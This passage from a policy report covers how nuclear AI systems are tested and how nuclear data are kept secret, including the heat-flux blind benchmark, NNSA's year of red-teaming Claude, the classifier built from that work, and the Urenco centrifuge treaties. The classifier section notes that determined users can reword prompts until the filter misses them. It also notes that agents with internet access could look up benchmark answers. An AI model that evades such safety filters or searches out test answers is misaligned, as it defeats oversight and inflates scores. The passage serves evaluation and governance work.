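A department that shares its records to train AI models has to keep some back if it also wants to test those models. Nuclear AI needs two kinds of test. A reliability test measures whether a system works well enough to use in a plant, and the main difficulty is finding enough test cases. A misuse test measures whether a general-purpose model could help someone make weapons material. The correct answers to a misuse test may be state secrets, which would limit who can mark it.

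### What regulators ask about plant data

In their joint paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators expect developers to test a system on data independent of the training data, and to look for gaps, bias and errors in both. The data should match the conditions in which the plant will use the system. For example, a camera system trained to spot fires in an ordinary outbuilding may work less well in a room full of safety equipment. Because readings drift over time, the regulators recommend monitoring the system for as long as it runs.

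How closely a regulator examines an AI system may depend on the consequences of failure and whether people have time to check the system's output before acting on it. A tool that helps engineers design safety equipment leaves time for checks, but an unnoticed error could be serious. Software that controls a reactor may act before anyone can check its output. AI can also cause harm indirectly. For example, a system might advise a plant to service its turbine less often. If the turbine then trips more often, the reactor may shut down each time, which puts extra demand on its safety systems. Testing the maintenance model alone would not reveal this problem.

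The IAEA guidance of 2025 also covers where data came from, who has permission to use them, whether they suit the purpose and how organisations can share them. The Nuclear Energy Agency's 2026 report on its exercise with a hypothetical anomaly detector emphasises outside checks more. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), participants suggested having the data independently verified and keeping records that an auditor can trace. They also wanted tight limits to stop a system from operating outside the conditions it was trained on.

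In *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data*, a report for NNSA, Eggers and Sample (2020) warned that bad data could at worst lead to sabotage or the theft of nuclear material. An attacker who can alter the test data could get a faulty system through its test, so whoever keeps the data also has to guard them.

None of these documents binds an operator. The three regulators state that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. The IAEA describes its recommendations as expert opinion, not a consensus of its member states, and the Nuclear Energy Agency only reported on an exercise. Operators are bound by national law, which requires a nuclear licensee to show its regulator that it has the risks under control, whatever technology it uses. The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and concluded in October 2024 that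 they were generally sufficient for AI, though some points might need clearer guidance. American operators will therefore mostly follow rules that the NRC wrote for other technology.

The regulators ask for independent test data but do not specify who should hold them. By default, the operator or its developer holds them, since they have the records. A developer who holds the test data can keep adjusting the model and retesting it until the score improves. The final score will then be too high, even if the developer is honest.

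### A blind test of heat-flux models

The Nuclear Energy Agency has tried a better arrangement. Its first international AI benchmark, a common test for comparing models, concerns the critical heat flux. Boiling water cools a fuel rod well until the heat passing through each square metre of the rod's surface reaches this limit. Above that limit, steam keeps the water off the metal, and the rod can overheat and fail. Designers must keep reactors safely below the limit, but they can't predict it well from theory, so they rely on formulas and a lookup table fitted to experiments.

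*Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules. The NRC supplied the training data, which it had already published, and participants could train any model on them. The data consist of 24,579 measurements in evenly heated vertical tubes, taken from 59 sources over 60 years. The OECD NEA calls this the largest public collection of its kind.

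The organisers also had 560 measurements from four other datasets. They gave participants the conditions of each experiment, such as the pressure and the width of the tube, but withheld the heat flux. The organisers then compared the participants' predictions with the measured values. About 250 of the 560 lay outside the range of the public data, mostly because the tubes were wider, so the organisers could test the models on unfamiliar conditions.

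In a presentation with the same title, Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2025) reported preliminary results for 48 models from 31 institutions, including reactor vendors, laboratories and two regulators. They compared the models' errors with those of the lookup table.

| Data | Points | Errors of the best models, compared with the lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Public data, available for training | 24,579 | a third to a fifth as large |
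| Blind data within the public range | about 310 | a half to a third as large |
| Blind data, tubes wider than 16 mm | 219 | about half as large |
| Blind data, very fast flow | 34 | no comparison possible |

The best models therefore beat the lookup table on unseen data, but by a smaller margin than on the public data. Le Corre and colleagues found no obvious sign that most models had memorised the public data. As they had expected, the models performed considerably worse outside the range of their training data. In wide tubes, neural networks did worse than tree-based models, which combine many simple yes-or-no rules.

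The organisers also tested whether the models' predictions made physical sense. They made up ten series of conditions in which only one quantity changed, such as the pressure, and plotted each model's predictions. Some models predicted the same value at every pressure, a fault that an average score could hide. Where there were no measurements, the models' predictions differed widely, even within the overall range of the public data.

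Developers more often test on part of the database that they set aside themselves. *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025) set aside 2,458 cases, a tenth of the same NRC data and more than four times as many cases as in the blind set. But if the training and test data both include measurements from one laboratory, a model can score well by learning the peculiarities of that laboratory's equipment, so a smaller set from other sources is a harder and more useful test.

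The benchmark has also tested AI systems that build models themselves. *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications* (2025) describes language-model agents that used the public data to develop a heat-flux model, which was then evaluated in the organisers' blind test. Secrecy is more important with agents, because one with internet access could search for the answers. *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data* (Bourisaw, McCants and colleagues, 2025) collects published measurements from unevenly heated tubes for the benchmark's second phase. These are useful for training but would make a poor blind test, because anyone can look them up.

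The benchmark is also less independent than a regulator would want before approving a system. Its coordinators came from Westinghouse and two American universities, one of which, North Carolina State, also entered a model. There is no evidence that anyone misused the blind data, and this overlap is acceptable in a research exercise. But when a test is used for a licensing decision, nobody with access to the answers should also enter a model.

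### Why 30,000 tests?

Even an honest custodian may not have enough data. Suppose a fault detector has a probability p of missing a fault, and that each test is independent of the others. The probability that it passes n tests without a miss is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

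Under the rule of three, a system with no failures in n tests has a failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the detector must pass 30,000 tests without a miss. If it misses one, it needs about 47,000 tests in all.

No operator has 30,000 real faults. A thousand similar pumps that each break down once every five years would supply 200 faults a year, so collecting that many would take 150 years. Even after six decades of experiments, the entire NRC heat-flux database is also too small. A perfect score on the 560 blind points would show only that a model's rate of unacceptable errors was below about 1 in 190.

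The tests must also be independent. A sensor that takes a reading every second produces 30,000 readings in a little over eight hours, but if they all come from the same failing bearing, they are closer to one test than to 30,000. A simulator can produce 30,000 different faults, but a perfect score on them is evidence of how the AI would perform in a real plant only to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

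This helps explain why the three regulators do not rely on testing alone. In their view, no method existed in 2024 to quantify how often an AI component will fail. They recommend putting simpler systems around the AI to limit the harm it can do. If an AI system fails once in 100 demands and a conventional backup also fails once in 100, both fail together once in 10,000 demands, provided they fail for unrelated reasons. The developer then only has to show that the AI fails no more than once in 100 demands, which takes 300 tests without a failure instead of 30,000.

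### Who should keep the plant's test data?

For reliability tests, the best custodian is usually an organisation that neither builds the system nor profits from it, such as a laboratory that works for several operators. Before development began, the operator would give the custodian some of its records, which the developer would never see. The custodian would test the finished model on these records and report the score to the operator and the regulator.

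The custodian should limit how many times a developer can submit a model for testing. Suppose an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer submits ten versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Real versions would resemble one another, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5%. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Joint Project on AI Platform for Nuclear Research and Education (AIxpertise)* describes a new platform that is to offer shared datasets and leaderboards until the end of 2028. Leaderboards encourage developers to keep trying. The agency should account for this, for example by letting developers practise on one dataset and using another only once, for the final ranking.

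Anyone should be able to confirm that nobody changed the test data after seeing the models. Before the test, the custodian can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the data file. If someone alters even one reading, the code no longer matches. The custodian can publish harmless pump data after the test so that other engineers can check the score, but then needs new data for the next test.

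If a regulator kept the test data, it could check the developer's figures directly. But it would need staff to prepare the data, and it might become reluctant to question a system that had passed the regulator's own test. Participants in the Nuclear Energy Agency's exercise saw a related difficulty, that giving regulators live plant data could shift legal responsibility away from the operator. A better role for the regulator is to approve the custodian and inspect its work.

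For an enrichment or reprocessing plant, the custodian also needs permission to hold sensitive data. In the American weapons complex, the custodian would probably be a government laboratory that did not build the AI system.

### How NNSA tests a model without handing over secrets

A company that wants to know whether its chatbot gives away nuclear secrets may not know what the secrets are. If NNSA told the company which answers were correct, the company would hold Restricted Data. So NNSA keeps the answers and runs the tests itself.

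According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year red teaming its model, Claude, in a secure environment, trying to make it produce dangerous answers. People with the right clearances can recognise when an answer contains accurate secret information without telling the company why it is accurate. NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff read it.

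Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a filter that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. Testing the filter raised a second secrecy problem, because Anthropic did not want to show the government its users' conversations. Instead, it generated artificial prompts from examples that NNSA provided, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the filter, NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, and the two repeated the process to improve the filter.

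In preliminary testing, the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4% even with no false alarms in 80 tests. At that rate, a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects would set off nearly 40,000 false alarms.

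The true rate may be much lower, but the filter did raise false alarms once Anthropic began using it on some real traffic. When events in the Middle East had people discussing nuclear weapons, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The filter also caught harmful prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. This made their prompts a small blind test, and in that respect better evidence than prompts written to develop the filter.

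The 94.8% describes only how well the filter handles prompts like those in the test. A person looking for weapons information can reword a question until the filter misses it, so a determined user may get past it more often than the test prompts did, although each attempt risks raising an alarm. Fault detectors for pumps don't have this problem, because a pump's faults don't change to avoid detection.

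Questions about nuclear production are probably the hardest to classify as harmless or dangerous. A question about how to build a warhead is easy to recognise as dangerous, but a student, a fuel company and a secret weapons programme may all ask how to keep a centrifuge running smoothly. Anthropic gives no separate results for enrichment or reprocessing.

The division of work was sensible, but Anthropic built the filter and also generated most of the data used to test it. NNSA could add a final step by writing a set of prompts that Anthropic never sees, running the filter on its own computers and giving the company only the score. The secret prompts would never leave the government, and Anthropic could not adjust the filter to fit them.

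### The American testing programme of 2026

NNSA's work with Anthropic was voluntary, like the rest of the government's testing of general-purpose models. The main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its work includes unclassified evaluations of national security risks. The House Science Committee (2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of these risks, but not nuclear weapons. CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations of models by May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

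That month CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies may supply models with some or all of their safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers can then measure what a model knows, including what it would normally refuse to reveal. This matters because anyone who steals the weights or gets around the safeguards gets that knowledge too.

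The spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should do the testing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). On 2 June President Trump gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government networks. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a secret benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

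The order does not mention nuclear risks or give DOE a role. That month the president also replaced NSM-25, a 2024 memorandum that had directed DOE to develop ways to test models for nuclear dangers. The White House's summary of the replacement, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), does not mention such tests. NNSA can still test models by agreement with companies, as it did with Anthropic, but the government's new programme is about hacking.

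The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the details of the voluntary AI testing programme, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the document was still secret on 10 September. The NSA's deputy director wanted access to all AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

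The programme excludes open-weight models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Tests for nuclear risks should include open-weight models. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so only testing before release can prevent harm.

### Results that outsiders cannot check

The government has good reasons to hold the data for nuclear misuse tests. It is legally allowed to know the answers, and it does not sell AI models. Keeping the questions secret also keeps the test useful, because developers can train a model on published questions, even by accident when they collect text from the internet.

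But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, such as an error in a tester's answer key or questions that cover only part of the subject. The NSA's benchmark has this problem, since the NSA helps to write the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this lack of outside validation. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that developers cannot see or contest the benchmark. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he wrote that they can decline the program but not the label.

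Even unclassified results may now be harder to get. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open results help other researchers, and pointed out that CAISI had publicly exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Businesses could use those findings to decide which models to avoid.

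That argument applies less well to nuclear tests. If NNSA announced that a certain downloadable model gave correct details of an enrichment process, it would tell every weapons programme which model to download. It would also confirm that the details were correct, as the government's lawsuit against *The Progressive* did for Howard Morland's article. NNSA should therefore be able to keep a bad result secret, at least until the developer has fixed the model.

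NNSA could still publish how it tests, how many prompts it uses, what share of them concern production and how it handles disagreements. It could do this without revealing any prompts or naming any models. Developers should learn their own results and be able to challenge them, through employees with clearances if necessary.

A second group of testers could also check the first group's work. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centres funded by the government, but not by AI companies, assess the NSA's standards. For nuclear tests, a weapons laboratory that had no part in writing the questions could write its own set and compare the results. But scientists at all three weapons laboratories use OpenAI's model, so none is a fully disinterested judge of that company's products. A check from outside NNSA would be more convincing. Auditors from GAO, Congress's audit office,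 who hold security clearances could inspect the questions and scores and publish their conclusions without revealing classified details.

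## How do countries outside the United States organise control?

Private companies own most of the American civilian nuclear industry, so the US government controls their data mainly through law. Some European governments also own shares in the companies that hold the data, so they can help appoint directors and vote against deals, which a licensing officer can't do. Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, is a good case for judging how much control share ownership adds, because it has both state and private owners and uses gas centrifuges, one of the most closely guarded civilian technologies.

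### Urenco's secrets

Urenco enriches uranium in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. The British and Dutch governments each hold a third of its shares, and the German utilities E.ON and RWE each hold a sixth, according to Urenco's *GRI Index 2025*. Urenco and its competitor Orano, a largely state-owned French fuel company, both depend on secret centrifuges from the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which they own jointly.

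Two treaties protect centrifuge secrets. In the Treaty of Almelo, signed in 1970, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop the centrifuge together (UK Government, *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process*, 1971). France joined them in 2005 in the Treaty of Cardiff, which covers ETC (UK Government, *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology*, 2007).

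Each treaty has a committee with one representative from each government, and all its decisions must be unanimous. The Cardiff committee decides whether any of ETC's centrifuge technology, including information and know-how, may leave the four countries. Any one government can therefore block a transfer. The committee can also give ETC binding orders. This is the closest existing arrangement to the joint control of data that He and Degtyarev want from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but it needs agreement among only four friendly governments instead of 48.

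The Treaty of Cardiff protects classified information "in any form", including electronic media and information built into equipment. If a model revealed how a secret centrifuge behaves, its weights would easily fit this wording.

Suppose ETC asked an AI company in London to build a fault detector from classified centrifuge records. Any engineer who saw records graded Confidential or above would need a security clearance from the responsible national agency and a reason to see them. The engineer would also have to be a citizen of Germany, the United Kingdom, France or the Netherlands, unless all four governments agreed to an exception. An American or Canadian on the team would therefore need an exception. Under the American Part 810 rule, by contrast, a Canadian can see many kinds of unclassified nuclear data without anyone applying for permission.

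The same rules would make an ordinary commercial cloud hard to use. Secret information must travel between the four countries by diplomatic bag or by another secure method agreed by their national agencies. Sending records to a server in Ireland, outside the four countries, would probably need a unanimous vote. A server in the Netherlands would avoid that vote, but the rule on citizenship would still apply if an American administrator could read the files. The practical choice is a closed computer in one of the four countries, run by cleared staff.

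The treaty also offers a way to address the shortage of failure records. Urenco and Orano have little reason to show each other what goes wrong in their plants. But the four governments must help ETC obtain, when necessary, any centrifuge technology that comes out of plants using its machines. This probably includes lessons from operation, so ETC could train one model on both companies' experience without either company seeing the other's records. ETC would own the rights to the results of its research.

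Pooling data from Urenco's plant in New Mexico would be harder. It is the only commercial enrichment plant in the United States, according to World Nuclear News, and its centrifuge records are probably Restricted Data under American law. Separate agreements with the United States, including the one in the Laka Foundation's *Treaty of Paris (2011)* (2011), cover centrifuge plants there. A common model for all of Urenco's plants would have to satisfy those agreements as well as the European treaties.

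The Treaty of Cardiff requires the governments to ensure that ETC's direct and indirect shareholders get no access to classified information through their shareholding. E.ON and RWE therefore could not use their stakes to demand centrifuge records for developing their own AI product.

A national agency in each country checks that companies follow the security rules. If secrets go missing, the agency must promptly tell its three counterparts and the committee, investigate, and report what it has done to prevent a repeat. Only the country where the loss happened can prosecute. A weak agency in any one country therefore weakens the whole system, which is a serious limitation given that A. Q. Khan took Urenco's centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s.

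Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2025* lists AI risk assessments and closer checks on critical digital suppliers among the company's cyber security projects. It reports that the London head office and the Dutch and German plants kept their certificates under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The certificates are evidence that these sites manage security in an organised way, but they do not show that their defences would stop a skilled spy.

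### Britain's ban on disclosing enrichment technology

Treaties bind governments, so each country needs its own laws to bind companies and individuals. Britain's main rule on enrichment is *The Uranium Enrichment Technology (Prohibition on Disclosure) Regulations 2004*. It applies to anyone in Britain and to British people and companies abroad, whether or not they work for the state or have promised to keep a secret. They may not disclose enrichment equipment, software or information to anyone if they intend the disclosure to help someone enrich uranium, or are reckless about whether it might. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison.

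Under the rule, nobody may assist with enrichment without permission, and this includes making enrichment equipment and testing whether it works properly. A fault detector for centrifuges does almost exactly this kind of testing. The ban covers software specially designed or adapted for use with enrichment equipment, and information about how to use the equipment. It does not cover a published method for detecting faults in any rotating machine, but it probably covers a version adapted to a secret centrifuge.

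Whether model weights count as software or information matters in one situation. A supplier may hand over software without special permission if it has good reason to believe that the government supports the customer's enrichment work. This exemption would cover software for Urenco's British plant at Capenhurst, but it does not cover information. A developer could therefore use it to deliver a finished detector to Capenhurst only if the weights count as software. Otherwise the developer would need another exemption or an authorisation from the nuclear regulator, ONR, which can approve single disclosures or whole classes of them. ONR could remove the doubt by issuing a class authorisation for models supplied to licensed enrichment plants.

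A person is reckless if they recognise a risk that the disclosure will help someone, or do not care whether it does, and disclose anyway. They are also reckless if they give no thought to an obvious risk. An engineer who pasted centrifuge fault records into a public chatbot without thinking could therefore commit a crime. As under American law, it is unclear whether a chatbot's developer is responsible for the model's answers, but a developer who found that the model revealed enrichment details and released it unchanged would have the weakest defence. In England and Wales, a prosecution needs the consent of the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, so a careless engineer would not automatically be prosecuted.

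British law exempts information that the public already has, unless someone published it illegally, so a leak does not free other people to repeat the secret. The regulations do not specify whether a new combination of public facts is itself public, which was also the hard question in the *Progressive* case. The regulations also exempt exports that already have a licence, so a company does not need permission twice for the same transfer.

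### Sensitive Nuclear Information in the cloud

A second British category, Sensitive Nuclear Information (SNI), covers more of the civilian industry. The UK Government's *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, Part 8* defines it as either any information that relates to uranium enrichment or could be used in connection with it, or information about activities at nuclear sites that the government thinks needs protection for national security.

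Read literally, the phrase "capable of use" in enrichment would cover much ordinary engineering information. *The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003* (2024), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's policy on classifying civil nuclear information, gives a narrower working definition, which covers information about civil nuclear premises that would be valuable to someone planning a hostile act. This would probably include camera footage that showed where the guards stand, but usually not records from a cooling pump in a fuel plant.

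The person who creates the information decides how sensitive it is, using the policy as a guide. SNI that could do moderate damage is marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE:SNI. SNI is marked SECRET if its loss could threaten lives or seriously damage national or nuclear security. Centrifuge information gets the additional marking ATOLL, and a joint security group for the centrifuge countries has its own handbook on sending it abroad. ONR suggests that companies consider tagging digital files that contain SNI. An AI team could then use software to exclude tagged files from a training set automatically, but the software would miss any file that someone had forgotten to tag.

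The law explicitly covers companies that store or transmit SNI for a nuclear business, so it can apply to a cloud provider whose staff never enter a nuclear plant. ONR also expects strong encryption in storage and in transit. When a company assesses a system, it should consider the cloud provider and "data sovereignty", meaning which country's law applies to the data. ONR does not ban foreign storage outright, but the company must assess the risk of sending SNI abroad and consult the government if the risk looks unacceptable.

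Encryption does not normally protect data while a computer is using them to train a model, a limit that also matters under the American export rules. A British fuel company that rents a foreign provider's computers for training therefore has to trust the people who run them. It takes a much smaller risk if it only stores encrypted backups there and keeps the keys itself.

According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) document *Sensitive Nuclear Information*, the customer normally checks a supplier's security before the supplier joins List N, a register that ONR keeps. The supplier then answers questions about how much sensitive nuclear information it holds and how it protects that information. ONR inspects a sample of these companies, sometimes without warning, and visits the riskier ones more often. The companies pay for this work, which may be a burden for a small AI firm with one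 nuclear contract but a trivial cost for a large cloud provider.

The Act gives the government power over SNI that people hold or control in the United Kingdom, so it may not apply directly to a foreign provider that holds the data only on foreign servers. ONR deals with this by holding the customer responsible for protecting the data wherever they are. That works only if the contract lets the customer inspect the provider, find out who can read the files and learn of a breach quickly. The customer must report a breach to ONR within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, but can't act in the meantime if the provider delays disclosing it.

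### The Dutch secrecy decree

Dutch law requires ministers to decide what is secret. The basic rules are in Staatsblad's *Geheimhoudingsbesluit Kernenergiewet* (1971), a decree since amended by Staatsblad's *Besluit van 19 juni 2009* (2009), among others. The original decree covers nuclear data received from the government, or with its consent, under a duty of secrecy, as well as data, research and working methods that ministers designate as secret in the interest of the state. In most cases several ministers must act together, such as those for economic affairs, defence and education. According to the explanatory note, this is a way to weigh secrecy against other interests, including scientific research.

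A private laboratory with a new result is therefore freer than it would be under the American presumption of secrecy. But ministers can also designate a whole field by publishing a notice, which would make results in that field secret from the start.

The Netherlands had kept centrifuge research secret since 1961 through internal rules. By 1971 these were no longer enough, because Urenco's first pilot plants were under construction and the new treaty required protection. The government rejected the simpler option of putting secrecy conditions in nuclear licences. A factory that makes centrifuges might never handle uranium and so might not need a licence, and a licence would not bind a former employee who still knew the secrets. An AI developer with a copy of the records might not need a licence either, but the decree would cover it.

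Anyone who holds such data must secure the building, admit only people whom the interior minister considers reliable, and show them no more than they need. The holder must appoint a security officer and immediately report suspected spying. Ministers can also require a register of who has had which data, and for how long. A register works for drawings and machines, but an AI model can combine a thousand files into one, so the holder should also record which data went into each version of a model and who has had a copy of its weights.

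Dutch judges have less say over nuclear secrecy than American ones. If the decree covers the information, a Dutch criminal court may not ask whether the state's interest required secrecy, whereas Judge Warren weighed the likely harm in the *Progressive* case. The Dutch rule spares the government from explaining a secret in court but leaves ministers as almost the only check on their own decisions.

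Ministers have applied the decree to early research. The Dutch website Kernenergie in Nederland recounts a controversy in 1988 over plans for laser research by the University of Twente and UCN, the Dutch partner in Urenco. The two set up a joint laser centre in March 1989. The next month, the economics minister told parliament that he had put research on laser enrichment under the decree because of possible proliferation risks, although commercial use was a long way off. Twelve years later, the American government did the same with the SILEX laser process. The Dutch minister acted at an earlier stage of the technology's development. Acting early gives better protection, but it restricts scientists before anyone knows whether the method will work.

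### Shares or laws?

These laws would apply even if Urenco belonged entirely to private investors. In 2015 the Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on new laws, considered what state ownership adds. Britain wanted to sell its shares, the German owners were considering it too, and the Dutch government had prepared a law to protect public interests in case of a sale. The council's opinion, in Staatscourant's *Advies Raad van State inzake Uitvoeringswet Verdrag van Almelo* (2017), was that state shareholdings were the most effective protection in the existing situation. A large shareholder could, for example, play a direct part in appointing the company's directors. The public interests it considered included maintaining the supply of enriched uranium as well as security, so its opinion does not prove that shares protect secrets better than laws do.

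The three governments agreed on a replacement in 2016, after difficult negotiations. Germany insisted on a company structure that ruled out a stock exchange listing. Two private shareholders, E.ON and RWE, then refused to accept the plan, mainly because they wanted to keep that option. As a result, the Dutch government could not send the bill to parliament, although all three governments supported it, and the ownership has stayed in thirds. If a state wants to change how a company handles sensitive data, it is safer to put that power in law before selling shares than to ask the new owners for it afterwards.

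In June 2026 Urenco announced that Britain had formally asked it to help make reactor fuel for defence purposes. Britain's nuclear submarines use weapon-grade uranium, which Britain stopped producing in 1962 and has since got from the United States. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) concludes that the treaties do not prohibit such help. The Treaty of Almelo forbids Urenco to make weapon-grade uranium for weapons but does not mention submarine fuel. It also bans governments from using the centrifuge commercially outside the partnership, but a military plant would not be commercial. The panel expects Britain to build a separate plant with ETC's centrifuges.

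Such a plant would also benefit from the operating experience of the civilian plants. Urenco has run centrifuges for decades, and its fault records could be used to train a fault detector for a new plant that had no records of its own. The treaties may restrict this use more than the panel suggests. Both allow a government to use information transferred to it only for the purposes of the collaboration, unless the partners agree otherwise. If the British government received Urenco's fault records under either treaty, it would probably need its partners' consent to use them in a military plant.

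The Netherlands and Germany seem likely to consent to the British plan. The Dutch foreign minister told parliament that Urenco was obliged to cooperate and that the plan would contribute to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. An accompanying memo said the government could not publish further details. The Dutch government gave no sign that it would ask parliament for approval. Germany had made no public statement by July. The panel suggests this may be partly because utilities, rather than the government, hold the German shares.

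The panel also found that any partner government could try to block the sale of centrifuges through its representatives in ETC. That would formally be an internal company decision, so the public might never learn how a government had voted or why. Export licence applications can also be confidential, but a law sets out the criteria for deciding them. The treaty's safeguards requirement would also not cover a military plant outside Urenco, so international inspectors might not see its records. The Treaty of Cardiff is stricter with France, where any enrichment plant using ETC's technology must stay under IAEA safeguards. Orano's plant is under these safeguards, even though it supplies low-enriched uranium to the French navy.

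Control is simpler still where the state owns the whole company, as Russia owns Rosatom. The government can order the company to share its plant data with a weapons laboratory, or to keep the data off foreign computers, without a treaty vote or the consent of private shareholders. But no foreign partner or outside owner can refuse such an order, and a regulator that objects has to challenge its own government's company.

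A regulator can do this if it has enough independence. The British state owns Sellafield, a former reprocessing site that holds the world's largest stock of civil plutonium. ONR found that between 2019 and 2023 the company running the site had failed to follow its own approved plan for cyber security and for protecting SNI. teiss' *Sellafield nuclear facility fined £332,000 over significant data security failings* reports the resulting fine. The fine was small for a company of that size and was paid by a publicly funded body, so it was probably a weak deterrent. But the public learned that one of the country's most sensitive sites had protected its data poorly for four years, which the state, as owner, had little reason to announce.

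## Would these controls stop a secret weapons programme?

A. Q. Khan's theft of Urenco's centrifuge designs in the 1970s is the best-known case of production data passing from a civilian plant to a weapons programme. Khan took the same kind of information that governments now want to keep out of AI training sets, and he had to get past the same kinds of control.

### What Khan took

Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined the Dutch research firm FDO in May 1972. FDO worked for UCN, the Dutch partner in Urenco. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) reports that Khan visited UCN's enrichment plant at Almelo within a week. He had no clearance for the plant but went back many times with his employers' consent. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* reports that colleagues saw nothing unusual in Khan walking around the centrifuge building with a notebook.

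In September 1974 A. Q. Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Late that year UCN, a Dutch centrifuge company, asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges, and he had unsupervised access to the documents for 16 days. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

The Netherlands had adopted its nuclear secrecy decree in 1971, so the problem was mainly that employers let Khan in without clearance. Dutch intelligence began watching him soon after he started work, because he asked about matters outside his own projects. American officials later twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, so that they could learn more. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but he won an appeal in 1985 because he had never received a proper summons. Kernenergie in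 Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* quotes a Dutch government working group that could not establish beyond doubt that he had deliberately kept secret data or passed them to a foreign power.

Export controls failed too. Pakistan began buying parts from Urenco's suppliers in August 1975, before Khan had left. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* shows that his network later bought aluminium and other goods with little difficulty, although some were on international control lists. Arms Control Wonk (2006) relays a report that a Dutch businessman was still sending centrifuge bearing parts to Pakistan in 2001.

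### Blueprints without know-how

The stolen blueprints were less useful than they might seem. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, describes them as incomplete and inaccurate plans for a machine that Urenco had already abandoned. They also lacked the designers' tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Khan's team could read a dimension off a drawing without knowing why the designers had chosen it or how much it could safely be changed.

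Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, just over two years after Khan's return. But Montgomery cites an estimate by Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer, that the finished design took six years, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed a simpler centrifuge themselves. Pakistan had been planning a simpler machine and dropped it for Khan's. Montgomery concludes that the spread of these designs slowed proliferation.

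That conclusion is stronger than the comparison allows. Pakistan might have struggled with the simpler machine too, and an average taken from successful programmes would leave out those that failed. The six years do show that a country with stolen drawings still needed machine shops, materials and a long period of trial and error.

The list of suppliers may have been as useful as the drawings, because it let Pakistan buy what it could not make. Khan then used many of the same channels to sell centrifuge technology to other countries. Libya ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges, about a million in all, but never had a working enrichment plant. Its engineers had the same incomplete plans and even less industry to support them.

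Records of how a centrifuge runs and fails, which are used to train fault detectors, would have filled part of this gap because they capture some of the experience that drawings omit. A government therefore has at least as much reason to guard these records as the drawings. But the records are useful to fewer people, mainly those who have built the same machine or a very similar one.

### The evidence on North Korea and Iran

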